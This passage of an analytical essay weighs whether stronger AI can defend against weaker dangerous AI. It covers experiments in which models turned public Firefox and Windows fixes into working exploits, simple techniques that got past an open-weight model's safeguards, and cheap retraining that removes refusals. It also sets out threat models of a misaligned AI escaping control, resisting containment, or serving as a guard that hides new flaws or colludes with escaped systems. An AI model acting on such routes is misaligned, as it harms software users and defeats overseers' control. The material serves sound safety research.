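2. The defending system is itself trustworthy.
3. The protection reaches the people who need it before an attack does.
4. Defence can win at that task, even if an attacker has to succeed only once.

Leading models are good at finding software flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 of them in critical software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, and had a head start of about five months over a comparable open-weight model. The other requirements are harder to meet.

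### When more capability favours the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both become more capable. In their model of software attacks, each side searches the same program and finds a random selection of its flaws. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the expected number of useful ones is

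A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Useful flaws if the defender finds as many | Useful flaws if the defender finds twice as many, up to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 40 | 24 | 8 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

If an attacker and a defender improve equally at finding flaws, the attacker gains until each finds half of them and loses ground after that. If the defender is stronger, the attacker starts losing ground sooner. But while both find only a few flaws, even a defender that is twice as good barely reduces the danger. The hope that stronger AI can defend against weaker dangerous AI therefore depends on the defender finding nearly every flaw, and nobody knows what share the best models now find.

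The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although programmers change software constantly. Another assumption is probably too pessimistic, because attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

In some contests, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides add resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider missiles fired at a ship whose interceptors sometimes miss. If the defence stops nine missiles in ten, ten missiles produce one hit and a hundred produce ten, even though the defender also has ten times as many interceptors. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but screening orders for synthetic DNA may follow the same pattern, since more dangerous orders would get through as attempts increase if screening catches a fixed share of them.

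### Fixes that have not reached users

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, release it and get it onto users' machines. Between the fix becoming public and reaching users, a period called the patch gap, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment tested whether an attacker with few resources could exploit this gap using the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model was given only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), GLM-5.3 was told to look for fixes that had not yet reached the main version, then chose the flaws itself and worked without further help. Its task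 was to build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. A criminal could use the same method to steal saved passwords.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took about 12. No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's, though the researchers had presented the work as a security exercise.

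The cost of about $1,000 per version understates what a first attacker would spend. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. An attacker who had already done this work could repeat the attack cheaply.

Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers spent around another $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attempt with better instructions or a more capable model might succeed. Early benchmark results suggested that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

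The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found it again in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla on Firefox's security long before this, so help from a leading developer had not removed every serious flaw that a follower's model could find.

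Anthropic had studied the patch gap in June. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave several Claude models 18 fixes for one component of Firefox. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Users had waited a median of 19 days for these fixes. The researchers tested the component alone, which is easier to attack than the whole browser.

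They also tried 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Claude Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Windows Autopatch, a relatively fast update service, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

A real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. But most cyberattacks already exploit known flaws that organisations have not fixed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Organisations often have good reason to delay fixes, because an update can crash a system or require downtime. Xiao and colleagues are especially worried about industrial controls and medical devices, which may accept updates only during fixed maintenance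 periods.

Finding a flaw first therefore does not protect users until the fix reaches them. Suppose the defender in the earlier example finds all 100 flaws, but only 80 fixes have reached users. An attacker who finds 50 of the flaws at random has about 10 that still work. An attacker who studies the published fixes for the remaining 20 could learn all 20. A leader that finds thousands of flaws may increase the danger for organisations that update slowly, because each published fix gives attackers another clue.

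Barry estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by six to seven months. That gives software makers time to fix a backlog of old flaws and speed up their updates. But once a trailing model can use a published fix to attack software that hasn't been updated, every new fix starts another race lasting hours or days, and the leader's original head start doesn't help.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they address. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Xiao and colleagues suggest a more lasting remedy: rewriting critical software in programming languages that prevent many common flaws, so that fewer fixes are needed. Stronger AI could help with that work.

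### Whether defenders can use the strongest models

During the OpenAI intrusion, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, explains that the models' safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not distinguish an attack from the response to one. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2. Its chief executive told Fortune (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", though Hugging Face has an interest in that view because it hosts open models.

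In this case the defender had the weaker model, and it was still useful. Defence does not always require the strongest system, especially when the defender knows its own network and can shut machines down. But a leading developer that wants its best model to protect hospitals and software companies needs to approve them as users before an emergency. Otherwise its safeguards may delay the defenders while the attackers use a model without safeguards.

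### Using the adaptation buffer

Much of the protection against misuse does not require a stronger model. Toner recommends using the adaptation buffer to prepare society for what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it. If developers can foresee the capability from tests three months before the leading model has it, and followers are five months behind that model, defenders have eight months.

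Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, as leaders do when they keep a model closed, or by forecasting capabilities earlier, for example with uplift studies. Toner would use the time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security and plan for recovery from large attacks. For biology, the suggestions include vaccines that work against many viruses and stockpiles of protective equipment. Toner warns that very fast AI progress could make the buffer too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous.

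*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops the use from causing its first harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. A company targeted by criminals who write convincing fake emails with AI can hide its staff's contact details (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence) and plant false documents among its secrets so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). Stronger AI could improve some of these measures, but a company can begin all of them without it.

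Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes developing defensive technologies faster than technologies that help people cause harm. He calls this "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and restates the proposal in *d/acc* (2025). It resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but its emphasis on decentralisation and democracy fits awkwardly with a plan in which one or two companies guard the world with AI that nobody else has. Widely available vaccines and secure software fit d/acc better.

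### Containing a lagging misaligned AI

Toner does not extend the argument about adaptation buffers to AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. One theoretical reason for optimism is the assumption that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

The name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

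Christiano assumes that people with aligned AI could copy whatever a misaligned AI might do to gain influence over the future. If misaligned systems controlled 1% of the world's resources, and people and their aligned systems controlled the rest, the misaligned systems should end up with only about 1% of the influence. A lagging system that escaped with few chips and little money would then continue to have little influence.

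The assumption can fail in several ways, many of which Christiano discusses. People may not know how to make an aligned system as capable as a misaligned one. Aligned systems may also have to wait for human approval or follow mistaken instructions. People need air, food and healthy bodies, so a misaligned AI could threaten them with a pathogen that would not harm the AI, and making the same threat in return would be useless. Even when the assumption holds, it only concerns shares of influence, and an AI with 1% of the world's resources could still kill a great many people.

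Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AI systems would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Good systems could fail because attacking may be easier than defending, and because people may not trust even a good AI enough to let it take the necessary action. Byrnes thinks that ordinary cybersecurity and resilience are unlikely to solve these problems and that only extreme measures might, such as forcibly stopping anyone from building AGI.

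A more hopeful argument is that a misaligned system may act while it is still weak if it expects its developer to replace it within months, since a small chance of success is better for it than none. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that such a system may also be overconfident or have aims short of taking over the world. People might then face several attempts they could defeat, if they noticed them, before a dangerous one.

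However, a system does not have to be smarter than its opponents to win. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. The number of running copies therefore matters as well as the model's quality. This favours the leaders for now because they control so many of the chips, but their advantage would be much smaller if thousands of organisations gave copies of a follower's model access to their own computers.

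### When the defender is misaligned

Using the strongest AI as a guard could create the danger it is meant to prevent. A system that searches the world's networks for runaway AI needs broad access and the power to act quickly, both of which would help a misaligned AI. The Hugging Face intrusion and Mills's reporting on models that resisted containment suggest that leading developers cannot assume their strongest systems are trustworthy. A guard trained similarly to an escaped system might share its flaw or even co-operate with it.

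This objection is weaker when people can check the guard's work. Xiao and colleagues counted a Firefox attack as successful only if it worked on the old version and failed on the corrected one, so they didn't have to rely on the model's own claim of success. Developers can test a proposed software fix in a similar way, although a misaligned model might hide a new flaw in it. Scientists can test a vaccine, but much more slowly. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a guard has reported every escaped system it found.

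A cautious developer could therefore use its strongest model for work that others can check, and let a weaker, better-understood system act on live networks. The Hugging Face case suggests that weaker models can be useful defenders, but one successful response is not much evidence that they could stop a more persistent system.

### Comparing the three dangers

The case for relying on stronger AI differs greatly between software attacks, biological attacks and a lagging misaligned system.

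| | Attack on software | Biological attack | Lagging misaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of defence | Days or weeks for browsers, often months for other devices | Months or years to develop vaccines and build stockpiles | Unknown, but monitoring must start before an escape |
| Cost of defence | Falling for finding flaws, still high for replacing old equipment | High, mostly before any attack | Constant monitoring and enough chips to match the system |
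| Whether people can undo the harm | Often, with backups and repairs | They can limit the spread but not reverse deaths | Perhaps after an early escape, not after a full loss of control |
| What stronger AI adds | Finds and fixes flaws before attackers exploit them | Speeds up design, but not all testing and manufacturing | May be essential, but only if it is trustworthy |

It is realistic to hope that stronger AI can defend software that updates quickly. Leading developers can find many flaws before attackers do, and software makers can shorten the delay before fixes reach users. Some attacks will succeed, but most victims can recover. A hospital with old equipment should expect much less help from a leading developer's head start. It needs backups and a way to keep treating patients when its computers fail.

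A health authority should not count on a better AI model to make up for preparations it has not started. If a pathogen spreads before a vaccine is ready, designing one in a day instead of a month would help, but people would still have to test, produce and distribute it.

There is too little evidence that a stronger AI can contain a misaligned one to justify letting a dangerous system exist on that assumption. A useful test would be to hide a less capable system in a large, isolated network and see whether a stronger one could find and stop it without exceeding its own permissions. Even if the stronger system succeeded repeatedly, the test would not show whether it would behave the same way once it had real power.

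## A worked case: Claude Mythos and the open-weight models that followed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so they could repair critical software before attackers had a similar model. By the end of August, anyone could download a model with much the same ability. The case is the fullest test so far of what a leading developer's restraint achieves when others are close behind, though it concerns only one kind of misuse.

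### From the announcement to the download

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that Anthropic withheld the model because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models soon and planned a general release once it had much better safeguards.

OpenAI was also at the frontier. The UK's AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured in two closed models that April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI made a more capable and more permissive specialised version in June, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies make organisations register before using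 their most capable hacking models. If OpenAI had sold its version to anyone, Anthropic's restraint would have achieved much less.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and a US government order then restricted access to them. Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 days later. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) says Z.ai used the order as a selling point, since nobody can revoke a copy that a customer has already downloaded. The customer must, however, pay for the hardware and handle safety alone. The case is not a clean test of voluntary caution, because from June the government was making some of the decisions.

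On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios, the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and let only vetted partners use the model in the meantime. That would put the release on 28 August, and Ament and colleagues also date it to August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
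| --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, withholds it from general release and starts Project Glasswing |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports that it and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| June | Anthropic brings out Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the US government restricts access to them |
| Mid-June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
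| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own study of GLM-5.3 |
| Late October | Serious software flaws and reported hacks come to light in quick succession |

From the announcement of Mythos Preview to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights took 143 days, or a little under five months.

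### How close GLM-5.3 came

CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues went further, concluding that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

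This evidence does not show that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 scored just below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, and Epoch AI had judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the previous trend. GLM-5.3 may therefore have been able to build working attacks but still been worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to do about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, came out only in November. Defenders had under five months if an attacker needs only the ability to build working attacks, and about seven if the attacker needs a model as strong as the best ones Anthropic had restricted.

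The gap in safeguards was much wider. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Skilled attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals anyway, so the figures are more informative about unskilled attackers, whom stronger safeguards might have slowed down.

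Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since a finding that a cheap rival is dangerous may encourage customers and governments to prefer Claude. The conclusion that Mythos-like models have arrived also supports Anthropic's earlier warnings. However, CAISI and the Japanese institute do not sell AI models, and their findings on capability are consistent with these results.

Z.ai defends releasing the model by arguing that defenders need cheap tools too. Alongside the model, it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws. A company can also run the model on its own hardware, often for much less than a closed model costs, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) points out. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, as its predecessor helped Hugging Face.

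That is a good argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for publishing the weights after only two weeks. Anthropic estimates that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to fix, not counting the time users take to install the update. Z.ai could have offered OpenVuln for several months while keeping the weights private, though it would have had to give up the advantage it was advertising, that nobody could take the model away.

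### What defenders did with the five months

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Help Net Security lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among those with early access. Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

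Companies that maintain their own software could act on such findings quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has published how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws were fixed. A 90-day report on the project had missed its second deadline by August, according to the security company Brinqa.

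Figures do exist for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the results almost five months after Project Glasswing began, around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The table compares the figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) with those on Anthropic's public dashboard two months later (Anthropic, 2026).

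| Stage | Just before five months | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 421 | 629 |

When GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had heard about roughly a tenth of the possible flaws and had fixed fewer than one in sixty. Anthropic's slowest step was checking the findings. Six outside security firms reproduce some of the flaws before maintainers hear about them, because maintainers already receive large numbers of worthless AI-generated reports. By November, 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had been checked this way. Anthropic had sent the rest directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false alarms. Reports doubled between the two dates in the table, while known fixes rose by only half. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly.

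These figures probably make the effort look somewhat worse than it was. Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce, and many of the reports were recent. The flaws may also be less serious than they first appeared. Where Garrity could compare severity ratings, Claude had put 91.5% of the flaws in the top two categories, while the maintainers had put only 51.3% there. But Garrity found just 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 421 on its dashboard, so the count of fixes could be too high or too low. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has some interest in the subject but no obvious reason to undercount fixes.

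Most hospitals, small companies and local governments did not get early access. They could still benefit if a partner fixed software they used and they installed the update. Volunteer maintainers mostly received reports from Anthropic instead of the model, and someone still had to write each fix.

Some of the defensive work did not depend on Mythos Preview. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used it with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Axios reports that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. Attackers as well as defenders outside Project Glasswing therefore had useful options from the start.

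### The events of October 2026

Software vendors were already publishing unusually many fixes before GLM-5.3 appeared. The monthly releases that Brinqa tracks matched the old record in April, broke it in June and rose far above it in July. Vendors had started using AI to search their own software for flaws, and in July Microsoft confirmed that it had a system for doing so.

Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show far more reported flaws than a year earlier, but no growth in the number that attackers exploited. Brinqa's August analysis found no matching rise in zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before a fix exists. These findings mostly cover the period before people could download GLM-5.3, so they are a baseline for judging its effect but cannot show that it was harmless. A count of exploited flaws also misses an increase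 in victims if criminals use the same flaws against more targets.

People online called what came next "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and others affecting GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code. Reports of hacks also increased. On 29 October, news broke that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals and that hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars. Companies that help victims respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert cautions that the Binance incident is a poor measure of AI's effect because cryptocurrency businesses have a long history of being hacked.

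It is unclear which models, if any, the attackers used. GLM-5.3 is a plausible contributor to the surge. Its weights had been public for about two months, long enough for criminals to start using them, and the Firefox experiment shows that it is capable enough. But researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a new flaw, or about 45 days after a fix appears, so some of October's disclosures could instead have come from defenders who found the flaws with closed models in the summer. Criminals may also have used closed models, or no AI at all.

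The question is hard to settle because no provider has a record of what criminals do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines. Investigators would need other evidence, such as software recovered from attackers' computers or records from companies that rent out chips. Until they have it, the lack of a proven link to open-weight models is only weak evidence that there was no link.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been tolerable

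A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the capability level that caused the alarm, and its weights had been public for over a month with little public sign that much had changed. He thought an open Mythos would have caused more attacks and done real damage, but that it would have sped up existing trends rather than suddenly increased the danger.

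Some people had expected much worse. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers would gain previously unknown ways into nearly all software. Anthropic warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security.

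These warnings concerned a model as strong as Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 was weaker, a quiet September is weaker evidence about Mythos than Lambert assumed. GLM-5.3 also arrived after software makers had spent nearly five months finding and fixing flaws, while an open Mythos in April would have arrived before that work. Attackers might then have been the first to find flaws such as the 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. A month is also a short time for harm to become visible, since criminals need to learn how to use a new tool and victims may not notice an intrusion for some time.

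The low number of fixes in open-source software, however, supports Lambert's argument. Most of the flaws Claude found there were still unfixed when GLM-5.3's weights came out. If those flaws had been enough to bring down essential services, the five months of preparation would not have prevented a collapse, yet none happened in September or October. One reason may be that, as Lambert points out, finding a flaw is only one step in an attack.

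Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the concern about flaws is too narrow. No single task holds most cybercriminals back, he says, so a private AI agent that helps with many ordinary tasks could change their business even if it isn't exceptionally good at finding flaws. On this view, the emergency began with GLM-5.2 in June, and counting newly exploited flaws would not measure it.

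On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software. He also credited some of the AI safety community with predicting a period of instability. He now distinguished between technology companies working much harder to keep people secure, which he considered tolerable, and public infrastructure going down, which had not happened.

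The most alarming predictions had not come true by the end of October, so people who made them about any model with Mythos-like skills should lower their estimates of the danger. But Lambert cannot infer from GLM-5.3 in September that an open Mythos in April would have been equally tolerable. It would probably have been less dangerous than Wiblin feared but more dangerous than the experience with GLM-5.3 suggests.

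### Delay, reduction or relocation

Restraint by Anthropic and OpenAI probably delayed public access to this level of hacking ability without effective safeguards by up to five months. That is close to the usual capability lag, as the basic delay formula predicts. Z.ai had little chance to learn from the outputs of a model that so few people could use, but it still caught up on roughly the normal schedule. It could learn from other companies' models, and it knew from April that this level of ability was achievable.

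Five months is the most time restraint could have gained, measured against a case in which Anthropic published or lost the weights. Anthropic was never likely to publish them. The more realistic alternative was to sell Mythos Preview through its own service, where it could have monitored customers and closed accounts. Criminals would then have got some help in April, but less than from an unguarded model, so restraint gained less time compared with that alternative.

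The restraint probably also reduced the harm, mainly for people who use products from large companies that update quickly. Those companies found serious flaws early and could fix them without waiting for volunteers. Much of the open-source software that other organisations rely on gained little before GLM-5.3 arrived. In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. Such attacks are still the most likely source of harm, and withholding a model does not protect organisations that don't install fixes.

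There is less evidence that restraint moved the harm elsewhere. Z.ai used the restrictions on Anthropic's models to promote its own, and because its safeguards are weaker, any customers it gained are easier to attack or can more easily get help with an attack. But Z.ai would probably have built GLM-5.3 anyway, and some defenders would have chosen it for its price. Showing that restraint moved the harm would require evidence that customers switched developers because of the restrictions, or that attackers turned to organisations outside Project Glasswing after its partners improved their defences.

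The leaders' caution did not prevent this dangerous capability from spreading. It gave some software makers enough time to prepare, but many volunteer projects needed longer. Some commentators, including in Lawfare, conclude that governments should stop trying to keep such models from bad actors and concentrate on securing computer systems. They are right that most of the effort should go into security, but a five-month delay is still useful if people can use it to make fixes.

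A future leader in Anthropic's position could use the time better. It could hire people to check findings before it starts a large search, pay maintainers to write fixes, and involve hospitals' software suppliers from the beginning. By November Anthropic had nearly 38,000 possible flaws on its list, so a model that found more would have added little protection without more people to deal with them.

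### Why the case is a poor guide to misaligned AI

Project Glasswing dealt with misuse. If Mythos Preview had been misaligned, it could still have caused harm inside Anthropic or on a partner's network, even without public access. Similarly, internal-only use did not prevent the Hugging Face intrusion during the same five months.

The defences also differ, because people can check that a software fix works, but developers have no comparable test for misalignment. A software flaw that people miss usually threatens only some users, whereas a full loss of control might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Society coped with thousands of unfixed flaws, but that is little reason to expect it to cope with a misaligned system.

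We can't count on even a five-month delay with dangerous misaligned systems, because the next company to build one could be another leading developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made its jump in hacking ability in the same month as Mythos Preview.

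## Spreading safety techniques and norms to other developers

Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders time, but it did not make other developers' later models any safer. To do that, a leading developer has to change how the others build and release their models. It can share safety techniques with them, agree on norms with them, or support laws that bind every developer.

### Techniques that are easy to copy

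Training from human feedback is probably the safety technique that has spread furthest. OpenAI and Anthropic published versions of it in 2022. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning rewards the first model for giving answers of that kind. Developers use the method to teach refusals, but it also makes a model more helpful, which gives them a reason to use it besides safety. DeepSeek used a similar method in the last stage of training R1. But the model keeps whatever dangerous knowledge it had. According to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, retraining on a few dozen examples undoes even fine-tuning meant to resist tampering within minutes.

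Testing tools are free too. AISI has offered Inspect, its software for evaluating models, to other organisations since 2024, and in June 2026 it published more of the software behind its own tests. A follower that adopts these tools pays only for staff and computing time, but testing may reveal a problem that delays its model's release.

Safety classifiers are small models that screen requests and answers. Mistral's Shieldstral checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and the company says it performs as well as models seven times its size, The Next Web reports. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have released similar tools. Businesses have a reason to install these classifiers because they don't want their chatbots to embarrass them, but criminals have no such reason.

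### The "Deep Ignorance" experiments

Retraining easily recovers knowledge that a safeguard only hides. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material.

1. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.
2. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the main training data.
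3. In the stricter version of the experiment, they removed all the flagged documents. In the milder version, a small classifier picked out harmless ones to keep for the last phase of training.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.
5. They tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology, then retrained them on the kind of text they had removed.

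The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. When questions didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models.

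The ten thousand steps of retraining took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and an attacker could keep going. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training material may be the harder part. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, which might stop an amateur but probably not a state.

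The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a harmful topic, helped with this. No combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text.

Filtering training data also limits what a model knows rather than how it tends to behave. Models trained without toxic text did not reliably behave better, so filtering offers little protection against misaligned AI. It is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

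Newer work suggests that developers could strengthen data filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting it. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much retraining text to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because frontier models are hundreds of times larger.

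### Which techniques developers report using

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that most frontier labs already filter their training data in a basic way. The makers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large amounts of data on viruses.

Developers of general open-weight models report few safety measures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. One, OpenAI's gpt-oss, included tests of what the model could do after malicious retraining. None of the ten mentioned training to resist tampering, staged release or ways to trace altered copies. DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these five measures. Developers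 may do more than they report, but they seem to be adopting mainly the easier measures.

UK AISI's researchers consider data curation and full-access audits two of the most important measures for open-weight models. In these audits, testers retrain the model to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Casper and colleagues, including several from the institute, list 16 unsolved technical problems, some of which affect these two measures. One is that nobody can yet predict which abilities will emerge from a given set of training data. In a test on gpt-oss, one attempt at data filtering was also ineffective, so another developer could copy the technique and gain little from it.

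### Voluntary commitments

The agreements below show how far shared norms have spread among companies.

| Agreement | Who joined | What they agreed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | Work together on safety research and, since 2025, share information about threats and flaws |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Mistral, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Publish a safety framework that defines intolerable risks |
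| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up internal controls, a team to run them, outside review and oversight by a board committee |
| Chinese convention on AI agents, November 2026 | 20 organisations, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi | Take eight measures, from better security to faster use in industry |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Follow ten principles for "human-centred" AI |

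Signing a safety commitment is easy, but keeping it can require a company to hire people to run tests or to postpone a launch because of the results. The Seoul commitments brought in the widest range of developers beyond the leading ones, but many signatories were slow to keep them.

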